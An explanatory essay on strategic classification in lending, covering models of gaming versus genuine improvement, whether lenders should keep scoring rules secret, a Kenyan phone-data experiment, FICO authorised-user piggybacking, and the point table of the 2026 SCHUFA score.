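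A published rule can help a lender learn what causes people to repay. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) describes earlier methods that experiment with the rule over time or use past changes in published rules. If a lender gives more points for savings one year, applicants save more, and repayment doesn't improve, then savings probably weren't what made people repay. The comparison works only if people know about the change and nothing else important happened at the same time. These methods also predict a number, such as the amount repaid, rather than a yes-or-no outcome.

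### What a lender could do with that knowledge

If a feature causes repayment, a stricter cut-off on it can help applicants become able to repay, as well as filter them. Suppose people with help from their families can repay a loan on an income of €1,800 a month, while people without it need €2,500. The lender can't see who has help. If it sets the cut-off at €2,500, everyone who raises their income to that level will repay, with or without family help.

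*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rule of this kind can end up making no mistakes. The proof assumes that the outcome is monotone in the causal features, that hidden factors matter only within a limited range, and that everyone in that range can move above it. The last assumption is strong. Someone with family help and €2,000 a month would have repaid anyway, but the lender will wrongly refuse her unless she finds another €500. The paper tests its theory only on synthetic data.

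The same knowledge matters for advice about recourse. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models a lender that gives such advice and then retrains its score on the people who followed it. If the advice is to open unused card accounts, applicants' scores rise but their ability to repay doesn't. The score becomes less accurate, so the lender changes it, and the old advice stops working.

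In the simulations, a score that ignored people's responses fell further behind one that allowed for them as those responses grew stronger. On partly synthetic loan data with the strongest responses, the model never settled when it was repeatedly refitted in full, but it came closer when it was adjusted in small steps. The experiments assumed what causes what, and a fitted model supplied the "true" outcomes even for the real Taiwanese credit card records. The results therefore show what a lender could gain from knowing the causes, but not whether it could discover them.

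### People just below the cut-off

Even when improvement works better than gaming, some people will prefer to game. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, each person can game, improve or do nothing, and the results of gaming and improving are uncertain. From reports about American credit scores, they estimate that gaming, such as paying to be added to a stranger's card account, typically adds 7 to 45 points, while improvement, such as paying bills on time, typically adds 45 to 85. In their simulations, gaming costs 20% of the value of being accepted and improvement costs 30%.

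If every gain within those ranges is equally likely, the choices are as follows. The net gain is the chance of acceptance minus the cost, with the cost measured as a share of what acceptance is worth.

| Points short | Net gain from gaming | Net gain from improving | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72% | 70% | Game |
| 20 | 46% | 70% | Improve |
| 60 | −20% | 33% | Improve |
| 80 | −20% | −18% | Do nothing |

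People who fall short of the cut-off by up to about 11 points choose to game, because a small boost will probably be enough and gaming is easier than improving. Raising the cut-off by 15 points moves them into the range where improving is the better choice. But someone who was 65 points short now gives up, and someone who used to pass by 5 points is now 10 points short and games.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under certain assumptions about scores and costs, the net effect is favourable if the cost of improvement is low enough. A lender that anticipates these responses sets a higher cut-off than one that doesn't. More people improve and fewer unqualified people game, but more qualified people game. Those qualified people aren't gaming by Cofone and Strandburg's definition, but the higher cut-off still burdens them. If the cost of improvement is too high, nobody improves, and a higher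 cut-off only changes who games.

The model optimistically assumes that everyone who chooses improvement becomes creditworthy. The simulations also exaggerate how much improvement raises a score. They use a scale from 0 to 1 and let improvement add between 0.45 and 0.85, or 45% to 85% of the range. On a FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850, a gain of 45 to 85 points covers only 8% to 15% of the range. The simulations exaggerate the gains from gaming in the same way, so they are a poor guide to how many people either action would get accepted.

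Alhanouti and Naghizadeh also find that lowering a cut-off to help a group can weaken that group's incentive to improve. When a simulated lender had to accept equal shares of African American and white applicants but ignored how people would respond, it lowered the cut-off for African Americans so far that fewer of them improved. A lender that anticipated people's responses met the same requirement while lowering the cut-off much less, and more African Americans became creditworthy.

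### Improvement lasts longer than a fake

These models score people once, which favours gaming. If a lender checked savings repeatedly, Anna would have to borrow from her brother again each time, while Ben would still have his money.

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, study people who face repeated tests and can move up or down a ladder of levels with growing rewards. Suppose a point costs €100 to earn through improvement and €40 to fake. In a single test, everyone fakes. But if 80% of an improvement survives until next year, it saves €80 then. Someone who values next year's money at 90% of this year's counts that as €72 today, so the improvement really costs her €28, less than the fake. In general, no ladder can induce improvement if

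(1 − βγ) × cost of improving > cost of gaming,

where β is the weight people give to the next period and γ is the share of an improvement that lasts.

Besides meeting this condition, the steps have to be the right size. If a step is too high, people fake their way up or give up. If it is too low and being at the higher level itself makes people better qualified, as when a promoted student gets more attention from teachers, they can fake their way up and rely on the higher level to improve them.

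Designers can easily get this wrong. Huang and colleagues simulated a ladder for borrowers whose starting points came from real FICO scores. When the designer overestimated by 10% how much of an improvement lasts, everyone gamed and the ladder lost 82% of its value to the designer. Underestimating it by 30% reduced that value by only 0.2%. Overestimating how far ahead people plan also did serious damage, as did underestimating by 30% how hard it is for them to improve. A lender that is unsure should therefore assume that its borrowers plan less far ahead, find improvement harder, and lose more of it between tests than its estimates suggest.

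## Does keeping the rule secret protect it better?

Stricter cut-offs, better weights and ladders of levels are all ways to limit gaming when people know the rule. A lender could instead keep the rule secret. The argument for secrecy has four premises.

1. People who know a rule change whichever features are easiest to change, so the rule predicts less well.
2. The lender can keep the rule from the people who would game it.
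3. People who don't know the rule leave their features alone, or change them in ways that do little damage.
4. No published rule would predict as well, even one built to allow for gaming.

Accuracy favours secrecy only if all four hold. Even then, the lender would have to weigh the extra accuracy against the interest that Vredenburgh describes, because people cannot plan around a secret rule or check how the lender applied it to them.

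### How secret rules get out

Lenders in Kenya and elsewhere in Africa offer small loans by phone and score applicants on how they use their phones, with a formula the lenders don't publish. In 2015, Bloomberg reported that a fraudster had studied one such lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to pose as different customers. Once he had worked out the rule, he took $30,000 in a day and vanished. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites the case as evidence that manipulation is a problem in this kind of lending.

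Repeated applications can reveal a secret scoring formula. A score that adds up k weighted features has k + 1 unknown numbers, the weights and a constant. If the lender tells applicants their exact scores, k + 1 suitably different applications are enough to solve for these numbers, so someone applying with 30 SIM cards could uncover a formula with 29 features. A lender that answers only yes or no reveals much less each time.

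People can also pool their results without any intent to defraud. Suppose the small loan scorecard were secret, but the lender told applicants their scores. Finn, Greta and Hugo have no missed payments and no other applications. Finn has one account and €1,250 in savings, and scores 70. Greta has the same savings and a second account, and scores 75. Hugo has one account and €2,500 in savings, and also scores 75. By comparing their profiles and scores, they learn that a second account adds 5 points, as does another €1,250 in savings. They don't yet know how many accounts or how much in savings they can add before their scores stop rising. More features require more algebra, but an AI assistant can do it from a list of profiles and scores.

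A monotone rule is harder to keep secret because people learn more from each shared result, as they do from each try at an eligibility checker. The earlier rule has four features with four levels each, which makes 256 possible profiles. If someone with levels 3, 2, 3 and 2 gets a loan, so would everyone at least as good on every feature, which settles 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 profiles. A refusal at levels 2, 3, 2 and 3 settles another 36. If the rule isn't monotone, each result settles only one profile.

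Many people want such knowledge so that they can game their scores. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the same study, mentions a search that found more than 50,000 websites and 3,000 YouTube videos containing the phrase "hack your credit score". These counts don't measure how much of the advice works.

### A half-kept secret

Some people learn a secret rule before others do. They may work for the lender, pay a broker or have a friend who has already applied. In Colombia, local officials learned how a benefit formula worked.

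The accounts example shows how this affects the lender's decisions. People deserve a loan if their true score is at least 30. Anyone who knows the rule can add up to 12 points to their score by opening accounts, and those who don't know it do nothing to raise theirs. Suppose there are ten applicants at each true score from 18 to 41, so that 120 deserve a loan and 120 don't.

| Who knows the rule | Mistakes with a cut-off of 30 | Mistakes with a cut-off of 42 |
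|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 120 |
| One in ten | 12 | 108 |
| Half | 60 | 60 |
| Everybody | 120 | 0 |

Keeping the rule completely secret is best, because the lender makes no mistakes and nobody spends anything. A lender that publishes its rule and raises the cut-off also makes no mistakes, but a lender does make them if the secret partly leaks. When half the applicants know the rule, every cut-off from 30 to 42 produces 60 mistakes. The lender also cannot easily find out how many people know the rule.

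People who don't know the rule are in the same position as people who find gaming too hard, so the result that Hu and colleagues proved for cases where gaming is harder for some people than for others also applies here. The mistakes at a cut-off of 30 let in undeserving people who know the rule, while those at 42 keep out deserving people who don't. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), a paper on people with incomplete knowledge of a rule, describes a related model by Bechavod and colleagues (2022) in which people see past scores only for others like themselves. The paper reports that decisions become unfair between groups when some groups see more of these examples than others.

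### Guessing at a rule built for people who know it

So far, people who don't know the rule have done nothing, but many would try to guess it. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study people who learn about a hidden rule from examples of past applicants and the decisions they received. Each person forms an estimate of the rule and makes the best response to that estimate. The paper defines

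price of opacity = error when people have to guess − error when people know the rule.

If the price is positive, the decision-maker predicts better by publishing.

This can happen because a rule built to withstand gaming works only if deserving people respond to it. Suppose the lender sets the cut-off at 42 and hides it. An applicant with a true score of 30 needs six more accounts, which cost her €600. If she guesses that the cut-off is 38, she opens four, spends €400 and is still refused. If she guesses 44, she thinks she needs seven and gives up because a loan isn't worth €700 to her. Nobody with a true score below 30 gets in, whatever they guess, because €600 can't take them to 42. Wrong guesses therefore add mistakes only by keeping out deserving people.

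Ghalme and colleagues give a condition under which the price must be positive, and a short count shows how such a condition works. Suppose the published rule is wrong about 5 people in 100, and hiding it would change the decision for 15. At most 5 of those 15 decisions were wrong to begin with, so guessing can correct at most 5 mistakes. It turns at least 10 right decisions into wrong ones, and total mistakes rise by at least 5. In general, if e is the share of mistakes under the published rule and d is the share of decisions that guessing changes, then

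price of opacity ≥ d − 2e,

which is positive whenever d is more than twice e.

This condition is easy to meet for a very accurate rule and hard for most credit scores. The models trained on the Taiwanese credit card records were wrong about roughly 18% of people, so guessing at the rule would have to change more than 36% of decisions to meet it. Secrecy can still add errors when fewer decisions change, but whether it does depends on which ones change.

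The comparison also uses the same rule whether or not the lender publishes it, but a lender that planned to keep its rule secret would not choose a cut-off of 42. Ghalme and colleagues have therefore shown that hiding a rule designed for informed people can backfire. If a lender could predict how people would guess at a secret rule, it could still do better with a different rule designed around those guesses.

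### Responding to last year's rule

Applicants often know the previous rule even if the current one is secret. Universities in some centralised admissions systems publish past cut-offs, for example. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) examines how many more mistakes a decision-maker makes when people know only past rules.

In their model, applicants arrive one at a time, and the lender may change its rule after each. An applicant who doesn't know the current rule estimates it with a weighted average of earlier ones:

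estimate = (latest rule + γ × the one before + γ² × the one before that + …) ÷ (1 + γ + γ² + …)

Each rule counts as 1 for a profile it accepts and 0 for one it refuses. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember past rules. With three past rules and γ = 0.5, the latest has a weight of 57%, the middle one 29% and the oldest 14%. A profile that only the latest rule accepts looks better than one that only the two earlier rules accept, so the applicant moves towards it if she can.

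Earlier research found that when the lender announces every rule, its worst-case number of mistakes is proportional to both the largest number of profiles any person can choose between and the Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension is a standard measure of how many mistakes a learner may have to make before it finds the right rule. Hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by a memory factor of 1/(1 − γ) in some settings and by k in others, where k is the largest number of different original profiles that people can disguise as the same one. The memory factor is 2 when γ = 0.5 and 10 when γ = 0.9. Shao and colleagues also give a method that increases mistakes by a factor of at most about k/(1 − γ), ignoring smaller factors.

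Memory matters because a correction takes time to work. With γ = 0.9 and a long history, a new rule has to be in force for seven rounds before it makes up more than half of what applicants expect. Until then, most of them are still responding to rules the lender has dropped.

The factor k has a different cause. Under the model's assumptions, an applicant who can't get accepted under an announced rule leaves her features unchanged, so the lender sees her real features and can learn from them. An applicant guessing at a secret rule may change her features and still be rejected. The lender then sees only the changed features, which people with up to k different original profiles could have adopted. Shao and colleagues find the same factor when the rule is public but people with no chance of acceptance still change their features arbitrarily. Part of the damage therefore comes from pointless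 changes, which secrecy makes more likely but which can also happen when the rule is public.

These worst-case results rest on demanding assumptions. Some rule must exist that would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it. The lender must learn after every decision whether it was right, although a real lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. People lose nothing by making any change within their reach, and the lender's method uses no randomness. The results also don't show that a lender needs to announce a stable rule. If the lender in this model found the perfect rule and kept it, the rule wouldn't stay secret for long, because applicants could infer it from the past, and there would be no further mistakes.

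### Changing the rule whenever it leaks

Many companies hide the rule, wait until it predicts badly and then retrain it on recent data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated the retraining with three behaviours, the first of which predicted the outcome best but was also the easiest to change. Half the simulated people found manipulation ten times as hard as the other half did. The errors below are average squared errors.

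| Rule | Weights on the three behaviours | Error on the data used to fit it | Error once people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Built to anticipate gaming | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

In the simulation, each retrained rule looked accurate on the previous round's data but failed as soon as people responded to it, and the process was still swinging back and forth after a thousand rounds. The researchers chose numbers that make gaming very damaging and assumed that people learn each new rule perfectly, so the simulation shows how retraining can fail when the rule doesn't stay secret, but not how often it does. In a second set of simulations, based on behaviour measured in Kenya, retraining came close to the best achievable accuracy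 after about four rounds and then got worse again.

Retraining can also destroy monotonicity. In the simulated population, more of the third behaviour always went with a slightly better outcome, yet after one retraining the lender's rule subtracted 2.34 points for each unit of it. A lender committed to a monotone rule could not have adopted that formula.

### When uncertainty does deter gaming

The case for secrecy is stronger when people dislike risk. Most people would make a change that costs €8 and is certain to bring in €10. If the change instead had equal chances of bringing in €20 or nothing, a cautious person might decide it wasn't worth €8. Björkegren and colleagues make this point about their own model, in which uncertainty doesn't affect the average response because they assume that people don't mind risk.

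Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) model how secrecy can discourage gaming in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. A worker has two tasks and knows which is easier for him. His employer doesn't know this, but wants both done. If the worker knows how much each task counts towards his pay, he can concentrate on whichever suits him. If he doesn't know which will count more, he has a reason to divide his effort so that he earns something either way.

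The same idea could help the teacher whose students Dana and Emil cheat in different ways. Dana has a copy of the test, and with equal weights an hour of cheating adds 2.5 points to her grade, while an hour of studying adds 2. Suppose the teacher says that a coin toss after the course will decide whether the test counts for 20% or 80%. An hour of cheating on the test will then add either 1 point or 4, while studying will still add 2. Cheating still adds 2.5 points on average, but a sufficiently cautious student would study instead. Emil, who copies homework, faces the same gamble with the outcomes reversed. Uncertain weights might therefore get both of them to study, which no fixed weights could do.

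Everyone bears the risk, however, including honest students who are much better at one task than the other. In Ederer, Holden and Meyer's model, the employer has to compensate the worker for this risk, so hiding the weights isn't always worthwhile. Hiding them tends to work better when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker only slightly prefers one of them. The worker also knows what the tasks are and that doing more of each will count in his favour. The employer hides only the weights, while most lenders hide much more.

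Another model, in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, covers a firm that scores people on some features that matter in themselves and others that are only correlated with quality. Publishing the rule can push people to invest in the features that matter, which can benefit the firm and even make its predictions more accurate. The people being scored do not always gain, however. In the accounts example, deserving borrowers have to pay to reach a published cut-off of 42.

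### Paying Kenyans to look like high earners

Björkegren and colleagues worked with the Busara Center in Nairobi to test the effect of disclosing the rule on 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Participants had an app on their phones that recorded more than 1,000 facts about how they used them, such as the number of calls and texts. The researchers registered the design in advance with the AEA RCT Registry. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what their phone use suggested about them.

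Each week, the app offered every participant a "challenge" of one of three kinds.

- In control weeks, participants got a fixed payment and had no reason to change their behaviour.
- A simple challenge paid for one behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call, up to a limit. A shilling was worth about one US cent. The app assigned the behaviour and the amount at random, and sometimes deducted money instead.
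- A complex challenge paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person.

The researchers used the control weeks to measure how people normally behaved and the simple challenges to measure how much they would change for money. In the complex challenges, which ran from November 2019 to January 2020, they randomly varied both the rule and what people knew about it. One group knew only the target and the reward, while the other also saw how much each behaviour counted and could try out different numbers in an earnings calculator. Once people had seen the rule for a target, they never received a hidden challenge for that target.

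Every rule added up at most three behaviours, each with a fixed weight, so each behaviour always counted in the same direction. The disclosed rules were therefore both transparent and monotone.

### Which behaviours were cheap?

Like Ebrahimi and colleagues, the researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person ½cd², where c measures how hard the behaviour is to change. A person who gets β cents per unit does best by choosing d = β/c. The last column applies that formula to a payment of one cent per unit.

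| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra units a week for 1¢ each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received from 6 to 10 p.m. | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls were easier to change than incoming ones. Complicated measures, such as day-to-day variation in the number of texts, were harder to change than simple totals. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change behaviour as someone at the 10th, and technical skill accounted for only a small part of the difference.

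The squared cost is an approximation. People's responses grew roughly in line with the payment, but they reacted less to deductions than to rewards. The experiment included few deductions, so this is only a hint that people may work less hard to avoid a penalty than to earn a bonus of the same size.

### Why the estimator shrinks cheap features

A standard model chooses weights that best fit people's normal behaviour. The researchers' estimator chooses weights that will fit best after people have responded to them. With one behaviour x, a weight β and a fixed amount a, the payment after gaming is

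a + β(x + β/c) = a + βx + β²/c.

If c were the same for everyone, gaming would add the same β²/c to every payment, and the researchers could cancel it by lowering a. Gaming does damage because c differs between people. Suppose two people normally send the same number of texts, and a rule gives 2 points per text. One responds by sending six extra texts and the other by sending two. Their scores rise by 12 and 4, creating an 8-point gap that is unrelated to what the rule is meant to predict. If the rule gives 1 point per text instead, they send three extra texts and one, and the gap shrinks to 2 points.

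Halving a behaviour's weight therefore cuts this noise to a quarter. Behaviours that are easy to change produce the most noise, so the estimator usually reduces their weights the most and moves some of the weight to behaviours that are harder to change. It doesn't exclude the easy ones, because they may still carry information. The estimator can even increase a behaviour's weight if the people whom the rule is meant to reward also find that behaviour easier to change.

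The two rules for guessing income, in US cents, show the effect.

| | Standard rule | Rule built to anticipate gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received from 6 to 10 p.m. | 0 | −0.12 |
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Fixed amount | 301 | 305 |

The weight on texts sent fell by 73% and the weight on calls by only 13%.

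### What disclosure cost

People who knew only the target often guessed the rule wrong. Those who wanted to look like high earners tended to send more texts and make fewer calls, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes could have been due to chance. Across all the hidden rules, 61% of the estimated changes went in the wrong direction. When the researchers disclosed the rules, 75% went in the right direction.

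The table gives the typical error in dollars, averaged over all targets. This error is the square root of the average squared difference between what people received under the rule and what they should have received.

| | Standard rule | Rule built to anticipate gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour, no incentive | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rule hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Disclosing the rule that anticipates gaming instead produced an error 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule, which avoided 59% of the increase. The estimates differ between versions of the paper. The 2020 version gave 23% and about 8%, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) gave 17% and 6%.

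The 9.3% figure combines two changes, a better rule and its disclosure. A lender that already used the better rule would have raised its error by 11%, from $3.71 to $4.13, by publishing it. So in this experiment, secrecy led to better predictions, even compared with a published rule built to withstand gaming. Wrong guesses did little harm, since the standard rule's error was only 3% higher when people were guessing than when they had no reason to change their behavior. The rules were far too inaccurate for the guarantee in Ghalme and colleagues' model to apply. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in people's incomes, so even the hidden rule was little better than paying everyone the same amount.

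### How far the Kenyan figures carry

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) repeats the main error figures and adds two reasons for caution. First, the researchers chose targets partly because the two rules differed on them, a criterion that was not in their original plan. They note that this tends to select rules that are sensitive to gaming, so disclosure might do less harm for a typical target. Second, for income alone, the advantage of the better rule under disclosure was well within the range of chance.

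The other is that some participants had already practised, in simple challenges that paid them to change the behaviours in the rule. When the researchers left those people out, the pattern reversed.

| People with no such practice | Standard rule | Rule built to anticipate gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Rule hidden | 5.12 | 4.41 |
| Rule disclosed | 4.68 | 4.11 |

Here the disclosed rules had smaller errors than the hidden ones. The differences could be due to chance, because the hidden-rule figures are very imprecise. Those figures also can't be simple averages over people. Leaving out 189 of 1,344 weekly observations could not raise the error from $3.78 to $5.12 if each counted equally, so a few rules with little data probably have a large influence. Still, the cost of disclosure is less certain than the headline figures suggest. The advantage of anticipating gaming is better supported, since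 the rule that anticipates it had the smaller error under disclosure in both samples.

A lender may be able to get much of that advantage without such an elaborate experiment. The researchers asked 171 people, including some experts, to predict how Kenyans would change their phone use if paid to do so. The predictions correlated only loosely with the measured costs (0.30). Yet in simulations for income, a rule based on the predictions cut the error under disclosure from $3.88 to $3.64, while one based on the measured costs cut it to $3.59. For intelligence, the survey made practically no difference.

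Before disclosing a rule, the researchers could also estimate how much accuracy they would lose by doing so. Their model predicted that the better rule's error under disclosure would be 9.8% higher than the standard rule's error with normal behaviour. In the challenges, it was 9.3% higher than the error of the hidden standard rule. The model was much less reliable for the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64.

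Keeping the rule secret was easier in the experiment than it would be in a credit market. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and the most anyone could win was about $10. The fraudster with the 30 SIM cards had months to study the same rule and could gain $30,000 from it.

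## What happened when credit scores became known?

Borrowers have much longer to respond to a rule than participants in the Kenyan experiment did. Americans have had many years to learn what raises a credit score, though never the full formula, and their record is long enough to include both gaming and improvement. Germans have had a published formula only since March 2026, so few have had time to act on it.

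### What American borrowers know

The best-known American credit score is the FICO score. Fair Isaac, the company that produces it, publishes the five categories of information it uses and the rough weight of each.

| Category | Approximate weight |
|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% |
| Amounts owed | 30% |
| Length of credit history | 15% |
| New credit | 10% |
| Mix of types of credit | 10% |

Fair Isaac also explains whether each of the main features raises or lowers a score. Paying on time and using only a small part of one's credit limits raise it, while a run of new applications lowers it. The company keeps the formula secret and warns that the weights differ from one borrower to another. So a borrower knows that paying down a card should help her score, but she can't calculate whether it will add 5 points or 50.

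### Buying a place on a stranger's card

That was enough information for people to start buying and selling credit histories. An American with a credit card can add someone else as an authorised user, who may spend on the account but doesn't have to pay the bill. Card issuers commonly report the account to the credit bureaus under both names. Someone who joins a 15-year-old card with a perfect record can therefore have 15 years of good history in her file within weeks.

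Parents and spouses had long added family members to their credit card accounts to help their credit. Brokers then began paying people with old accounts in good standing to add strangers, who usually never received a card. The practice became known as piggybacking.

One purchase lengthens the buyer's credit history and adds on-time payments to it. If the card has a high limit and a small balance, the purchase also lowers the share of her available credit that she is using. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, studying was the best strategy because it raised both scores together, but here gaming has that advantage, because it improves several features at once.

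Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner studied how piggybacking affects credit scores in *Credit Where None Is Due?* (2010), using a nationally representative sample of credit records. They found that it can raise scores materially, especially for people with few accounts or short histories. One old account changes a file with a single other account far more than a file with twenty. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh put the typical gain at 7 to 45 points. These estimates don't measure how many people have paid for piggybacking, or how many of those later failed to repay.

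In 2007 Fair Isaac announced that the next version of its score, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. That would have ended the trade wherever lenders adopted the new version, but a wife who had managed the household's card for 20 years as an authorised user would also have lost the record of it. American law had tried to prevent this since the 1970s, when many married women had no credit history because the accounts were in their husbands' names. Regulation B requires lenders that use credit histories to consider accounts that both spouses may use. A credit file generally doesn't show whether an authorised user is the cardholder's wife, his son or a paying stranger, so the company could not simply exclude the strangers.

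In 2008 Fair Isaac partly reversed its decision to stop counting authorised-user accounts. FICO 08 counts them, but tries to recognise purchased ones and reduce their effect. Fair Isaac has not published how it does this, so it defended a partly public rule by adding another secret part. A genuine authorised user whose account looks purchased may lose points and have no way to find out why. Lenders could also keep using older versions of the score, which lack the filter.

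Some people who piggyback are in the same position as Carla in the loan scorecard example. A careful young woman with no credit history deserves a loan, and being added to her mother's card helps her get one. A stranger who pays to be added to a card with the same 15-year history and then defaults is gaming the score, but the added line may be identical in both files.

### Reminding borrowers to look

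Knowing their credit scores has also led people to behave better. For *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021) ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 customers of Sallie Mae, an American student lender. They emailed a randomly chosen group of borrowers every quarter to remind them that they could view their FICO score. The other borrowers could also view their scores but received no such emails.

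Borrowers who received the emails were less likely to fall at least 30 days behind on a payment, by under one percentage point, and their scores rose by less than one point on average. In a survey, they were less likely to overestimate their scores. Apparently, some had thought their credit was better than it was and took more care once they knew their scores.

Those averages include people who deleted the emails unread, so the effect on those who looked must have been larger. The improvement was still small, though the emails cost little to send. Borrowers learned their own score but not the formula behind it, so the experiment doesn't show what publishing the full formula would do. It does show that people who want a better score don't necessarily look for a trick. Paying bills on time counts most toward the FICO score, and for most borrowers it is also the most obvious thing to try.

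### Twelve criteria that add up to 999

SCHUFA disclosed much more than Fair Isaac. Before the reform, it calculated six different scores for banks, shops and other industries, and gave consumers a seventh that matched none of them, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Consumers and companies now see the same score, which SCHUFA calls the world's first completely transparent credit score. SCHUFA describes the points for each criterion on its website, and Jäger (2026) lists the point ranges for all twelve criteria in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*.

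| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Payment defaults | none 264; settled at least two years ago 152, one year ago 135, more recently 100 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | none 117, one 82, two 44, three or more 0 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | none or one 99, two 71, three 40, four or more 0 |
| Time at current address | under seven months 0, then 6, rising to 63 after ten years and 94 after twenty |
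| Age of oldest credit card | no card 24, new card 0, rising to 81 after fifteen years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | no contract 18, new contract 0, rising to 49 after ten years and 69 after twenty |
| Instalment loans taken out in the past 12 months | none 66, three or more 0 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | no loan or up to three years 61, over six years 0 |
| Property loan | has one or guarantees one 55, otherwise 0 |
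| Identity check | reported 38, otherwise 0 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | no credit line or over two years 36, under one year 0 |
| Instalment loan status | repaid 19, never had one 9, open or badly ended 0 |

The twelve maximums add up to 999. The scale starts at 100 because even a recently settled default earns 100 points. Anyone with an open default gets no score, and companies that ask learn only that the default exists.

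SCHUFA records a default only if the claim is undisputed and remains unpaid after at least two written reminders. Once the debtor pays, she gets 100 points, then 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA normally deletes the entry three years after payment, which returns her to 264 points. This last gain of 112 points is more than twice the previous two combined. Because these periods start when she pays, each month of delay postpones all of the gains, so the rule rewards prompt payment, which a lender would want.

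SCHUFA explains that an inquiry from a debt collector also lowers the score for twelve months, but its description of the criterion doesn't include how many points it takes off. Someone with such an inquiry can't work out her score from that description alone.

### Three criteria that change direction

Nine of the twelve criteria are monotone. A longer stay at an address never costs points, for example, and neither does one inquiry fewer.

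The exceptions are the age of the oldest card, the age of the oldest bank contract and the status of instalment loans. Someone whose oldest card or bank contract is new scores worse on that item than someone who has none. SCHUFA gives 9 points to someone who has never had an instalment loan, 0 while she is paying one off and 19 once she has repaid it, so a first loan lowers her score by 9 points before repayment leaves it 10 points higher than at the start.

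Ranking the three situations by their points would restore monotonicity on paper. It wouldn't help anyone who has to move from one situation to another, because a person must have a loan before repaying it.

As on the small loan scorecard, one action can change several criteria. Suppose someone opens her first current account with an overdraft, and the bank reports that it has checked her identity. She gains 38 points for the check, which SCHUFA adds as soon as it receives the report. But she loses the 18 points she had for having no contract and another 35 for the bank's inquiry, so her score falls by 15. A year later, the inquiry has lapsed and the contract earns 12 points, so her score is 32 points higher than before she opened the account.

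### What people can change cheaply

Huertas names "influenceability" as one of SCHUFA's four principles for the new score, so SCHUFA wants people to influence their scores. How much room this leaves for gaming depends on how hard each criterion is to change. SCHUFA doesn't publish a ranking of the criteria from easiest to hardest, but their requirements suggest one.

| What it takes | Criteria | Maximum points |
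|---|---|---|
| One identity check | Identity check | 38 |
| Holding back from new credit, accounts and purchases on account | Both kinds of inquiry, new instalment loans, revolving credit | 318 |
| Borrowing for a shorter time, or borrowing and repaying | Remaining term, instalment loan status | 80 |
| Years of waiting | Address, oldest card, oldest bank contract | 244 |
| A mortgage, or a clean payment record | Property loan, payment defaults | 319 |

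The first two rows account for 356 of the 999 points. Many people already have most of these points and so have little to gain, but someone who has applied for a lot of credit could gain many more.

Take Ida, who has never defaulted and has no loans. She has had a bank account for four years and a card for eight months, and she moved house eight months ago. Over the past year, banks have checked her on three occasions and shops and phone companies on four, each more than a month apart. Her bank has confirmed her identity. Her points are

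264 + 23 + 14 + 6 + 36 + 66 + 61 + 9 + 38 = 517.

Expatica, a guide for foreigners, puts the boundaries between SCHUFA's classes at 642, 709 and 776 points, so Ida is in the lowest class that still has a score. If she applies for nothing for a year and pays for her shopping up front, she gains 117 + 99 = 216 points. That brings her to 733, in the second-highest class, not counting any points she gains as her card, account and address get older.

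Whether Ida has gamed the score depends on why she stopped. SCHUFA counts inquiries because people with many of them default more often, and somebody short of money may well apply in many places. Ida's new score is accurate if her finances have recovered, but not if she has only postponed her applications until after the mortgage interview. Inquiries are still harder to game than they look, because the people SCHUFA most wants to detect badly need credit and will find it hardest to go a year without applying for any.

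SCHUFA weakened this protection so that people can compare offers without losing points each time. It counts all inquiries and new contracts of the same kind within 28 days as one. An applicant who applies for three cards over a year gets 0 points on that criterion, but she gets 82 if she applies for all three within four weeks. Someone who applies everywhere in one month is therefore scored the same whether she is comparing prices or desperate for money.

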